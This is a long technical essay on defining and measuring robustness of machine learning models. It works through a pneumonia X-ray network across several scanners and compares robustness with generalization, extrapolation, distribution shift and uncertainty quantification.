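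Suppose, for example, that a network checks three new X-rays, each from a different patient, for pneumonia. Each patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of correct answers. Whatever the network answers, it gets all three right under one set, two right under three sets, one right under three sets and none right under one set. Across the eight sets, that makes 12 right answers out of 24, or 50 percent, which is what coin tosses would average. If the network does better than chance under some sets, it must do worse under others.

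For a finished network, this can be shown without a theorem. The X-ray network gets 8 percent of patients wrong at its home site, and its accuracy would be close to zero in a clinic that received only patients like those 8 percent.

The theorems rule out a claim about all conceivable data, so the engineers have to limit the domain and need a reason for where they set the limit. The theorems are not a reason for pessimism about five particular scanners, because they give equal weight to worlds in which a shadow on the lung has nothing to do with pneumonia, which isn't the case in any real hospital.

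### Where the range comes from

Freiesleben and Grote suggest choosing a domain by asking which changes might occur and which worst case the user needs a guarantee for. They also ask whether the deployment data resemble the training data, whether the deployment data change naturally over time, whether people adapt to the model in ways that hurt its performance, and whether the model changes its surroundings. The last two questions matter more to the bank that predicts loan defaults than to the X-ray department.

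The natural starting point for setting the range of changes is expected use. Purchase records show which scanners the hospital owns, and appointment records show how many patients each one serves. The range also needs an end date, because conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020, when a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated several times and both signs were less common.

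Appointment records don't include accidents, such as a worn detector or a wrong exposure setting. The engineers can check fault logs and ask the technicians about these. Hazards can also occur together. With five scanners, four exposure settings and three patient positions, testing each one separately takes 12 tests, but there are 60 combinations. A network may work on images from an old scanner and on underexposed images, yet fail on an underexposed image from the old scanner. Engineers who run only the 12 tests should claim robustness only to one change at a time.

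If someone may try to fool the network, the domain depends on what they can reach. A fraudster with access to the image files can change every pixel slightly, while one who can only tape something to the detector changes a few pixels a lot. A limit on the largest change per pixel would exclude the second attack. For Ashtiani and colleagues, any transformation that should leave the label unchanged is a candidate, including small rotations and added fog. In a later paper, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) say a major drawback of the standard theory is that it fixes one type of change, which "realistically cannot be known by the learner". Some researchers have therefore looked for methods that protect against a collection of perturbation sets. A tester can similarly try sets of increasing size and report the largest for which the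 claim holds.

### Measuring a single drop

On the fifth scanner, accuracy falls from 92 to 80 percent, a drop of 12 percentage points. The same change sounds fairly harmless if described as a fall to 87 percent of the home value, and alarming if described as a 2.5-fold rise in the error rate, from 8 to 20 percent.

For one network with a fixed accuracy under its original conditions, the choice between these measures only changes how the result is expressed. A limit of a five-point drop from 92 percent accuracy is the same as a limit of 13 percent on the error rate, or about 1.6 times the original error rate. When the engineers apply one tolerance to several networks, the choice can change which ones pass. Under a five-point tolerance, a network that falls from 99 to 95 percent passes, although its error rate is five times the original. A network that falls from 70 to 64 percent fails, although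 its error rate rises by only a fifth.

A hospital that wants to know how many additional wrong diagnoses to expect per 100 patients can use percentage points. The ratio of error rates is more useful to a buyer who pays for a network because its errors are rare. Researchers have built other measures for comparing models, such as the corruption error and effective robustness.

Accuracy also gives a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equal weight. On the fourth scanner, the network makes four more errors per 100 patients than at home, which is within the tolerance. If 8 of the 100 have pneumonia and all four additional errors are missed cases, the network misses half of the sick patients in addition to any it already missed. The hospital should then set a separate tolerance for missed cases.

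### Worst case, average and most cases

Write *d*(*m*) for the drop on scanner *m*, *D* for the set of scanners, *α* for the tolerance and *w*(*m*) for a scanner's share of the patients. Worst-case robustness requires that

max over *m* in *D* of *d*(*m*) ≤ *α*

Average-case robustness requires that

Σ *w*(*m*) · *d*(*m*) ≤ *α*

Probabilistic robustness allows a small share *ρ* of exceptions:

Pr[ *d*(*m*) > *α* ] ≤ *ρ*, with *m* drawn according to *w*

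Suppose the fifth scanner serves 2 percent of the patients and each of the others serves 24.5 percent. The drops are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 points, and the tolerance is still five points.

| Way of combining the drops | Result | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 12 points | No |
| Plain average | 4.4 points | Yes |
| Average weighted by use | 2.7 points | Yes |
| Share of patients on a scanner with a drop above 5 points | 2 percent | Yes if *ρ* is 5 percent, no if it is 1 percent |

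The tolerance definition must hold "for all" changes in the range, so a claim is judged by its worst case. The result on the fifth scanner therefore refutes the claim, however few patients that scanner serves. Freiesleben and Grote intend this, and they contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by how likely it is.

Someone who prefers one of the other rules can still use the definition by changing the claim. If the target is accuracy over all the hospital's patients and the intervention is a switch from the home scanner to this mix of five, the domain contains a single change and the network passes, but the claim covers only the hospital's overall result. The engineers can instead remove the fifth scanner from the domain, which reduces the worst drop to four points, but then the claim doesn't cover patients on that scanner.

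A network can pass the weighted rules even if it fails completely on one scanner. If it were wrong about every patient on the fifth scanner, a drop of 92 points, the weighted average drop would rise to only 4.3 points and the share of patients above the tolerance would stay at 2 percent. The network would still pass both tests at a *ρ* of 5 percent.

The worst case is still not the right rule for every purpose. If the hospital examines 10,000 patients a year on these scanners, the fifth scanner accounts for 200 of them and 24 additional errors. The fourth accounts for 2,450 patients and 98 additional errors, so a manager who wants to prevent as many errors as possible should start there. But if the fifth scanner is the portable one in intensive care, its 24 errors affect the patients least able to survive a mistake. Weighting scanners by their share of patients also makes sense only if nobody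 picks a scanner to fool the network. A fraudster who learns about the fifth scanner will use it every time, even though it examines only 2 percent of ordinary patients.

There are compromises between the average and the worst case. One raises each drop to a power *q*, averages the results and takes the *q*-th root. For the five scanners with equal weights, this gives 4.4 points when *q* is 1, 5.9 when it is 2 and 10.2 when it is 10, and it approaches 12 as *q* grows. The network therefore passes or fails depending on *q*, and it is hard to say what a given *q* means for a patient. Another compromise is the average over the worst-served tenth of patients. These are the 2 percent on the fifth scanner and another 8 percent on the fourth, and their average drop is

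(2 × 12 + 8 × 4) / 10 = 5.6 points

This exceeds the tolerance, and a hospital manager can understand the figure without knowing any statistics.

### Setting the tolerance and testing against it

The hospital can set its tolerance by comparing the network with its doctors. Suppose the doctors, working without the network, are right for 87 percent of patients with every scanner. The network is then worth using as long as its accuracy is at least 87 percent, so the tolerance is five points. On the fifth scanner, patients would be better off if the doctors ignored the network.

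A tolerance is of little use if the test is too small to check it. Suppose the engineers measured the 88 percent on the fourth scanner with 400 images. The 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. Even if the home accuracy of 92 percent is exact, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The measured drop of four points therefore doesn't show that the network meets the tolerance. To reduce the margin to one point, the engineers would need about 4,100 images.

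How the drops are combined also affects the margin. With 400 images from each scanner, the plain average of 4.4 points has a margin of about 1.4, so the true average could exceed the five-point tolerance. The weighted average of 2.7 points has a margin of about 1.5, so it stays below the tolerance even at the high end. The fifth scanner clearly fails, because its drop is at least eight points even at the low end of its margin.

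Worst-case results are especially sensitive to chance. If the true accuracy were 88 percent on all five scanners and the engineers tested each with 400 images, the lowest of the five measurements would on average be about 1.9 points too low, making the worst drop appear to be 5.9 points when it was really four. A hospital that wants a worst-case claim therefore needs more test images from every scanner, including the one it rarely uses.

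### Robustness to most changes

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) applied the probabilistic rule to changes of single images. They consider adversarial training overly conservative because it lets a few rare changes determine the result. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, they draw random changes *δ* from a stated distribution, for example one in which all changes up to a certain size are equally likely. The network *h* passes on this image if

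Pr[ *h*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* ] ≥ 1 − *ρ*

Their score is the share of test images on which the network passes. It can differ greatly from average accuracy under random changes. Suppose one network fails on 2 percent of the changes to every image, while another fails on every change to 2 percent of the images and never fails on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 98 percent. With *ρ* at 1 percent, the first network passes on no image and the second passes on 98 percent of them. With *ρ* at 5 percent, the first passes on every image.

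Training a network directly for this score is difficult, so Robey and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. For each image, the training program draws random changes and minimizes the average loss over the worst share *ρ* of them. The earlier average over the worst-served tenth of patients is the same kind of calculation.

One experiment compared DALE, a form of adversarial training, with other methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per color value.

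| Training method | Unaltered images | Average under random changes | Correct for at least 99% of changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

On the 99 percent criterion, the new method leads DALE, its closest rival, by 5.7 points, slightly less than the "more than six" that Robey and colleagues state. It also loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images. Under attack, however, it is no better than ordinary training, and DALE is far ahead. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DALE trailed the new method by only 2.6 points on the 99 percent criterion and classified 52 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with 3 percent for the new method.

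Robey and colleagues also explain mathematically why requiring robustness to "most" changes is so different from requiring it for "all". They study an idealized problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in *n* dimensions. The accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness is at most proportional to 1/√*n* for any *ρ* above zero, but when *ρ* is zero, some loss remains however large *n* is. This fits the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, which an adversary could fool but which would pass the probabilistic test at almost any practical *ρ*.

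A small *ρ* therefore offers little protection against an attacker. It is reasonable for scanner noise, provided that the distribution of *δ* resembles the noise of real scanners. Uniform noise within a box around each image is easy to generate, but few detectors produce it. The tester also needs about 300 random draws per image, all without failure, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of changes cause an error.

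### Posterior agreement

All the measures so far require the correct diagnosis for every test image. A hospital with a new scanner may have thousands of images but no radiologist with time to label them. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho et al., 2025) proposes a measure that needs no labels. It extends posterior agreement, an existing theory for validating models, to shifts in which the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers does not.

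The basic idea is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers before and after a change. A simplified version multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and adds up the products. If the network's probability of pneumonia moves from 0.95 to 0.94, the agreement is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 ≈ 0.90

If it moves from 0.95 to 0.55, the agreement falls to about 0.55. Accuracy would not register this change, because the answer remains "pneumonia".

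Carvalho and colleagues tested posterior agreement on adversarial changes and on domain generalization, where a model is applied to data from sources not used in its training. They varied the type and size of the shift and the share of cases affected. They report that posterior agreement distinguishes between models better than accuracy-based measures do.

Agreement is useful for detecting a problem early, but without labels nobody can tell whether stable answers are correct. A network that reports "clear" with complete certainty for every image would have an agreement of 1. Agreement also needs its own tolerance, and "agreement may fall by 0.1" means less to a hospital than "five more errors per 100 patients". An engineer could use agreement to decide which new scanners to examine first, then have a radiologist label images from those scanners.

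### Robustness curves

A single result at one noise level doesn't show how quickly a network gets worse as the noise increases. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, draw a curve instead. They add random noise to the numerical inputs and measure the error over the whole test set, then repeat this with fresh noise. From the repetitions they estimate *θ*, the smallest number for which

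Pr[ error with noise ≤ *θ* ] ≥ 0.95

The error is the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct values. The curve shows *θ* divided by the error without noise, for noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At level 1, the noise is as large as the normal variation of the input.

Levene and Harris did this for five data sets, each with its own network, and found that the Gompertz function, an S-shaped formula from the study of growth, fits all the curves very well. The error typically rises slowly up to a point they call the knee, then steeply, and levels off when the noise has hidden the useful information.

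They also rank the data sets with an index between 0 and 1. To compute it, they rescale the fitted curves to the same height and measure the portion of the noise range where each curve lies below the others. The table compares this index with the noise level at which *θ* reaches twice the original error, with noise added to every numerical input.

| Data set | Index (higher is more robust) | Noise level at which the error bound doubles |
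|---|---|---|
| Cancer death rates | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 0.28 | Not reached at 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The network for cancer death rates ranks first on the index, but its error bound is the first to double. At the knee of its curve, where slow growth supposedly ends, the bound is already almost 18 times the original error. Rescaling the curves to the same height removes the information about how far the error rises, which is what a tolerance limits. The index describes the shape of a curve and shouldn't be used to rank robustness.

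The doubling points have weaknesses too. Levene and Harris tested the first two networks on the same 31 data points they had used for training, which tends to make the original error small and any increase look large. In the heart disease data, at most 9 of the 28 inputs are numerical and receive noise, which may be why the error never doubles.

The curves are still a good way to present results. A hospital that tolerates a 50 percent rise in error and one that tolerates a doubling can each read their own noise limit from the same curve, and neither has to accept the manufacturer's tolerance.

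### A different tolerance in learning theory

In learning theory, "tolerance" has another meaning. Theorists ask how many training examples a method needs before its error comes close to that of the best model in some family. In the adversarial version, both errors allow changes up to a radius *r*. The tolerant version that Ashtiani and colleagues introduced in 2023 relaxes this by giving the best model the larger radius mentioned earlier:

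error of the learned model at *r* ≤ best possible error at (1 + *γ*)*r* + *ε*

Here *γ* is their tolerance and *ε* is a small margin. Suppose *r* is 0.030 and *γ* is 0.1, and the best model in the family has an error of 10 percent at 0.030 and 12 percent at 0.033. An ordinary method has to come close to 10 percent, while a tolerant one only has to come close to 12 percent. Ashtiani and colleagues defend the looser target by pointing out that nobody knows exactly how small a "small" change is, so there is little reason to aim for exactly 10 percent.

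The relaxation can greatly reduce the number of examples that theorists can prove to be sufficient. With it, the number grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is, whereas the best known guarantees without it may require a number that grows exponentially with that dimension. For the first method in the 2023 paper, the number also grows roughly like (1 + 1/*γ*) raised to a power that increases with the dimension of the input space. When *γ* is 0.1, the base is 11, which makes the guarantee unusable for images. A second, more complicated method avoids this exponential growth.

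In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues showed that a simple method can give the tolerant guarantee. It trains a model against the worst changes within the larger radius, then answers each new case by majority vote over the model's answers at points in a small neighborhood around it. They also proved that some such step after training is necessary for certain families of models, because no method that returns an unmodified member of those families can give the guarantee.

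A "tolerance of 0.1" in a paper might therefore be a target tolerance, meaning that accuracy may fall by ten points, or it might instead mean that the comparison allows changes 10 percent larger. In the work of Robey and colleagues, who call *ρ* the "tolerance level", it would instead mean that a network may fail on 10 percent of the changes to an image.

Testers can still use the reasoning behind *γ*. If a network passes at a radius of 0.030 and fails at 0.033, its success depends on the exact radius, and the report should include both results.

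### Common errors

A common error is to choose the range after seeing the results. A manufacturer who sees the fifth scanner's result may drop that scanner from the test and report a worst case of four points. Excluding the scanner is legitimate if the manufacturer discloses it and the hospital can keep that scanner's images away from the network. Even then, the engineers should test the remaining scanners again with new images. Suppose ten scanners all have a true accuracy of 87 percent and the engineers test each with 400 images. If they keep the five with the best results, the measured accuracy of those five will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

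Researchers can also choose a measure after seeing the results. After looking at their curves, Levene and Harris recommended the doubling point for the two data sets where the model predicts a quantity, and the knee for the three where it identifies a diagnosis or a digit. For breast cancer with noise on every input, the knee allows no noise, while the doubling point allows a level of 0.30. A rule chosen this way needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

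Leaving out the tolerance is another error. "Accuracy remained robust, at 88 percent" gives the result but not the standard for calling it robust. The writer might have accepted 80 percent as well. Readers who know the home accuracy can calculate the drop and apply their own tolerance, but they can't check the claim if the report gives only the word "robust".

Many tests also use only one level of severity. Suppose one network loses 1, 2 and 15 points when the images are brightened by 2, 5 and 10 percent, and another loses 3, 4 and 5. A tester who stops at 5 percent will recommend the first network, although it does much worse at 10. Severity can also have more than one dimension. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the error bound doubled at a noise level of 0.15 when every pixel received noise, but only at 0.46 when each pixel had a one in four chance of receiving it. A claim that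 the bound stays below double for noise up to 0.3 would therefore be true only in the second case.

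## Telling robustness from generalization, extrapolation and uncertainty

A test report can state its data, measure and margin of error and still not be about robustness. A robustness result compares a target before and after a change, and many good results in deep learning compare nothing. Suppose the manufacturer of the X-ray network publishes four figures:

| Published figure | What it measures | Is it a robustness result? |
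|---|---|---|
| Right for 92 percent of new patients at the home hospital | I.i.d. generalization | No, because there is no second condition |
| Right for 85 percent of children, after training on adults only | Extrapolation | Only with the figure for adults and a tolerance |
| Expected error of 8.1 percent over the coming year | Uncertainty about performance | No, because it averages over all conditions |
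| At most two points less accurate at six named hospitals | Robustness | Yes |

Freiesleben and Grote argue that none of the other three concepts can replace robustness.

### Low error on familiar data

A model i.i.d. generalizes if it has low error on new data drawn independently from the distribution of its training data. Freiesleben and Grote call this necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained show why it isn't enough, since they did very well on new images from the sources of their training data but much worse on images from Spain.

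It is harder to defend the claim that generalization is necessary for robustness. A constant classifier, such as a network that reports "clear" for every image, has learned nothing, yet its answers are robust to every change of input at a tolerance of zero. If each hospital has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, its accuracy is also 50 percent in every hospital. The classifier meets the tolerance definition because that definition limits only how much a target changes and doesn't require a good initial value.

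Freiesleben and Grote's reasons for treating good generalization as necessary for robustness are about usefulness. They write that if a model generalizes poorly, "robustness is the least of its problems", and they consider a robustness analysis meaningful only once generalization is good enough. This is sensible advice about which claims are worth making, but it doesn't follow from their definition. They also expect a model that fits its training data poorly to do poorly after a shift. That is usually true, but if the home hospital's scanner is faulty, a network might be right for 75 percent of patients there and 90 percent elsewhere.

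Ben Braiek and Khomh also call i.i.d. generalization necessary for robustness, and under their definition it nearly is. We can read their tolerance as a minimum level of performance, say 80 percent, and count "no change" as part of the domain. A robust model must then reach 80 percent on unchanged i.i.d. data, which the constant classifier fails to do.

Generalization can also look like a kind of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that scores well on its test data but does worse in a similar setting, because the data were not representative. They say its performance is not robust to changes in the sampling of the test data. On this view, drawing a new sample of patients counts as a change. The worst-case rule is useless here, since one possible sample contains only patients whom the network gets wrong. But the claim that accuracy stays within two points for 95 percent of samples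 makes sense, and it is a claim about generalization. This is compatible with Freiesleben and Grote's thesis, because they deny only that robustness reduces to generalization.

### A theorem that links the two

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Robustness and generalization*, proved that one form of robustness implies one form of generalization. Write *z* for a case, meaning an image with its correct label, and *s* for a training set of *n* cases. The learning algorithm *A* turns *s* into a model *A_s*, and ℓ is the loss. Before seeing any training data, we divide all possible cases into *K* cells. The algorithm is (*K*, *ε*)-robust if, for every training set *s*, every case *s_i* in it and every case *z* in the same cell as *s_i*,

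|ℓ(*A_s*, *s_i*) − ℓ(*A_s*, *z*)| ≤ *ε*(*s*)

In Xu and Mannor's definition, the target is the loss on a training case, the modifier is the case itself, the domain is the cell containing that case, and the tolerance is *ε*(*s*), which may depend on the training set. They treat robustness as a property of the learning algorithm, whereas most claims about the X-ray network concern one trained model.

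Let *L* be the expected loss on a new case, *L*_train the average loss on the training cases and *M* the largest possible loss. If the training cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

|*L* − *L*_train| ≤ *ε*(*s*) + *M* · √( (2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *n* )

The two terms correspond to two reasons the losses may differ. A new case may differ from the training cases in the same cell, which changes the loss by at most *ε*(*s*). The training set may also contain too many cases from some cells and too few from others, and the square root limits the total imbalance.

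Take losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 training examples and 95 percent confidence, so that *M* is 1 and *δ* is 0.05. The second term is then

*K* = 100: √( (138.6 + 6.0) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.12

*K* = 10,000: √( (13,863 + 6) / 10,000 ) ≈ 1.18

With 100 cells, the expected loss is within *ε* + 0.12 of the training loss. With 10,000 cells, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because two losses between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. Engineers can merge cells to reduce *K*, but larger cells contain less similar cases, which tends to raise *ε*. They may also choose *K* after training, which raises the second term slightly, from 0.120 to 0.128 for 100 cells.

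Images need far too many cells. With only 16 pixels, each either dark or bright, there are 65,536 possible images and, with two labels, 131,072 cells. Keeping the second term at 0.12 would then take about 12.6 million examples.

Xu and Mannor also give values for neural networks. With cells of width *γ*, they show that

*ε* = *α^d* · *β^d* · *γ*

where *d* is the number of layers, *α* limits the total size of the weights entering any unit and *β* is the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies. For ten layers with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, *ε* is 1,024*γ*. Getting *ε* down to 0.1 requires cells about 0.0001 wide, which means more than 10,000 cells for a single pixel. The theorem helps explain why stability on similar cases favors generalization, but this version gives no usable guarantee for a network that reads X-rays.

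Other researchers have built on the bound. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) lists applications from adversarial examples to facial recognition. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) reports that later work improved the second term but left the role of *ε* unchanged. It also notes that an algorithm that isn't robust in this sense may still produce a model that generalizes well, so generalization doesn't imply robustness.

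Robustness in Xu and Mannor's (2010) sense guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data, but it doesn't limit the error itself. The constant classifier is an example. Two cells are enough for it, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones. It is wrong about everyone in the first and right about everyone in the second, so *ε* is 0 and the whole bound is about 0.03. Its training error is therefore a good guide to its error on new patients, although both may be around 50 percent. The preprint of Xu and Mannor's paper defines generalizing as having an expected loss that doesn't exceed the training loss in the limit of many examples, whereas Freiesleben and Grote require low error.

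The preprint also proves that an algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust". An algorithm is weakly robust if, as the training set grows, its average loss on nearly all test sets of the same size exceeds its training loss by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. This condition is very close to the definition of generalizing, so the equivalence is not very surprising. The result assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, so it gives no assurance about performance at another hospital.

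### Generalization to other distributions

A more serious alternative to the term "robustness" is "out-of-distribution generalization", which means good performance on data from a distribution other than the training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote prefer "robustness" for three reasons. First, out-of-distribution generalization has no agreed success conditions, since it leaves open which distributions count, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and whether the model must also perform well on the training distribution. Second, it covers only performance in deployment, while robustness can also apply to predictions and explanations. Third, robustness is a causal concept, so it can guide engineers who want to improve a model.

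The complaint about success conditions applies equally to the word "robust" used alone. Someone who claims out-of-distribution generalization to six named hospitals, with a drop of at most two points, has stated everything the tolerance definition requires. The causal argument depends on a view of robustness that Schuster and Boge dispute. The wider range of targets is the best of the three reasons for separating robustness from generalization, because nobody would call it generalization when a heat map stays the same after the input image is slightly brightened. Ben Braiek and Khomh repeat the other two arguments but can't use this third one, because they restrict the target to predictive performance.

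In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan ask whether anyone can still separate data inside the training distribution from data outside it when a large language model has trained on virtually the whole internet. A tester can measure robustness to a change in prompt layout without answering that question, by comparing the model's accuracy before and after the change.

Some writers use "robust" for generalization itself. King (2024), in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*, calls a model robust if it generalizes to new data beyond the training and test data, and reliable if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. His "reliability" is close to what other researchers call local robustness. He adds that reliability essentially indicates that a model has learned relevant features, but a classifier that gives the same output for every input is perfectly reliable in this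 sense and has learned none. King says he doesn't want to enter the debate about these words, so readers can treat the difference as one of terminology.

King's account of the LHC Olympics, a particle physics competition, includes results on both generalization and robustness. Eighteen methods searched three datasets for a signal that the organizers had not disclosed. About half found the right signal in the first dataset, and many reported a signal in the second, which contained none. These results show generalization, or how well the methods did on new data. King also reports that the more strongly supervised methods did well when the signal was known in advance and worse when it differed from the one assumed. This result compares performance under two conditions and shows a failure of robustness to a change of signal.

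### Data outside the training range

Extrapolation means making predictions for data that lie geometrically outside the region covered by the training data. Freiesleben and Grote note that researchers disagree about how to draw this region. Suppose a new X-ray counts as inside if the brightness of every pixel falls within the range found at that pixel in the training images. With 50,000 training images, a new image from the same hospital has a 2 in 50,001 chance of falling outside the range at any given pixel. If an image had 100,000 pixels that varied independently, only about 2 percent of new images would be inside. Real pixels don't vary independently, so the share would be larger, but an ordinary image can still count as extrapolation under this kind of rule.

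Freiesleben and Grote argue that extrapolation is at most a kind of robustness. Their main reason is that in extrapolation the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same and only the data differ, whereas a robustness claim may cover changes in that relation.

Two kinds of distribution shift make the argument clearer. Write *p* for probabilities in the training data and *q* for probabilities in use, with *x* for the image and *y* for the correct diagnosis. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define them as follows:

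Covariate shift: *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

Label shift: *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but a given image is as likely to show pneumonia as before. Under label shift, the share of sick patients changes, but sick and healthy patients each produce the same kinds of images as before. Lipton and colleagues describe a network trained in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5 percent.

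Suppose our X-ray network flags 80 percent of sick patients and 5 percent of healthy ones. Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift leaves these two rates unchanged. If 20 percent of patients have pneumonia, accuracy is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 95 = 92 percent, and a flagged patient has an 80 percent chance of being sick. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 50 percent, accuracy falls to 87.5 percent and that chance rises to 94 percent. A claim that accuracy drops by at most five points in such an outbreak is a robustness claim, and it holds without extrapolation because no patient's image need lie outside the training range.

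Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with a COVID-19 model that later variants of the virus made outdated. This example is less suitable. The variants cause different symptoms, so *p*(*x* | *y*) changes, but label shift requires it to stay the same. The example still supports their argument, because the relation between symptoms and diagnosis has changed.

Covariate shift needn't involve extrapolation either. In the earlier example, the network was right for 95 percent of patients who can walk and 80 percent of bedridden ones. If the share of bedridden patients rises from 20 to 60 percent, accuracy falls from 92 to 86 percent, even though the training data contained plenty of both. Testing the network on children after training it on adults may require extrapolation, because some of the children's images may resemble nothing in the training data. Claims about random seeds don't concern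 a new range of data.

The kind of shift also matters in practice because, under label shift, a hospital can estimate the share of sick patients without any new diagnoses. The network flags a share of 0.05 + 0.75*q* of all patients, where *q* is the share who are sick. If it flags 42.5 percent, then *q* is 50 percent. The method requires that training included both sick and healthy patients and that the network flags them at different rates, so it fails for the constant classifier, which never flags anyone.

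It also gives wrong answers if the hospital misjudges the kind of shift. Suppose 20 percent of patients are still sick, but a new scanner makes the network flag 15 percent of healthy patients instead of 5. The network now flags 28 percent of all patients. The formula then gives a sick share of about 31 percent, so the hospital would prepare for an outbreak instead of checking the scanner.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) developed a method to distinguish these cases without labels. It combines the diagnostic network's outputs with those of a second network, which learns general image features without using diagnoses. They tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, and report that it effectively separates changes in the share of sick patients, changes in the images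 and mixtures of both. An alarm from such a method indicates that the modifier has changed but not whether accuracy has, so it isn't a robustness result.

### Expected error and the worst case

Uncertainty quantification estimates how unsure we should be about a prediction or a model's performance. Researchers usually separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as an X-ray too blurred for any expert to read, and better modeling can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, such as that caused by having only three training images of a rare disease, can be reduced with more data or a better model.

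Freiesleben and Grote see three differences between uncertainty estimates and robustness. An uncertainty estimate weights each scenario by its likelihood, while robustness treats every scenario in its domain equally. The estimate also covers all possible scenarios, whereas a robustness claim covers only those in its domain. Finally, uncertainty is a matter of degree, while a robustness test gives a yes or no result.

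Suppose a software fault turns one X-ray in 1,000 into a negative, with black and white reversed. The network is right for 92 percent of normal images and 30 percent of negatives. Its expected accuracy is

0.999 × 92 + 0.001 × 30 ≈ 91.9 percent

so the fault adds less than a tenth of a point to the expected error. But if the domain includes negatives and the tolerance is five points, the network isn't robust, because its accuracy on them is 62 points lower. Removing negatives from the domain changes the verdict to yes, while the expected error stays the same as long as the fault can occur.

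The differences in weighting and verdict are partly a matter of convention. Probabilistic robustness also weights changes by their likelihood, and setting a limit turns an uncertainty estimate into a verdict. If the hospital allows large drops for up to 1 percent of images, the network passes despite the fault.

A more lasting difference is the information each approach needs. Calculating an expected error requires a probability for every scenario, and Freiesleben and Grote argue that such probabilities often make no sense or are unavailable for learning algorithms, data splits and deployment distributions. A worst-case test needs only a list of scenarios. To write that list, the engineers still have to judge which scenarios are likely enough to matter, including scanner faults but leaving out meteorite strikes, but they don't have to assign each one a probability.

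Robustness and uncertainty estimates can work together. Freiesleben and Grote think robustness is more useful for evaluating a model as a whole and uncertainty for single predictions. A doctor, for example, can give less weight to a prediction with high uncertainty. Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest using uncertainty estimates to find the limits of the domain on which a model can be robust. They recommend a separate check for unusual inputs, because uncertainty estimates are unlikely to be dependable for such inputs.

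High confidence is not evidence of robustness. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was very confident in its wrong answers. But a robustness claim can also be about confidence. An auditor could test whether about 90 percent of patients with an output of 0.9 have pneumonia, first in the original hospital and then in a second one.

### Robustness as a part of reliability

Grote and colleagues use "reliability" as the wider term, which includes both accuracy on data from the training distribution and robustness when the distribution changes. Statistical theory can offer guarantees for accuracy on the training distribution, and a large test set gives a good estimate of it, provided that nobody uses the test set to choose the model. For robustness, researchers mostly rely on experiments, because distributions can change in many ways and the available theory works only under stylized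 conditions.

Reliability also depends on the people who use a model. Suppose the X-ray network is right for 92 percent of patients in each of two hospitals. In the second, for every 100 patients, the radiologists wrongly overrule the network for ten and correct its mistakes for two. The final diagnoses there are right for only 84 percent of patients, although the network is as accurate as in the first hospital. Testing the network alone would miss this. Grote and colleagues say that hospitals would ideally run randomized trials to find out whether a model helps doctors make better decisions. The tolerance definition could cover such cases if its target were the final diagnosis.

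Computational reliabilism, an approach that Grote and colleagues discuss, treats robustness analysis as one of four safeguards that justify trust in a model's output, along with verification and validation, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Its defenders hope to justify trust without having to understand the model's inner workings. Grote and colleagues object that the record and the experts are useful only where a field already has settled standards for using such models, and that introducing a model may disrupt those standards. Courts, for example, still disagree about how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk.

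Other philosophers want to inspect how a model reaches its answers. Grote and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would stay accurate on any photographs where wolves stand in snow and huskies don't, so a robustness test limited to such photographs would miss the fault. An explanation that marks the snow would reveal the fault, if the explanation method is reliable.
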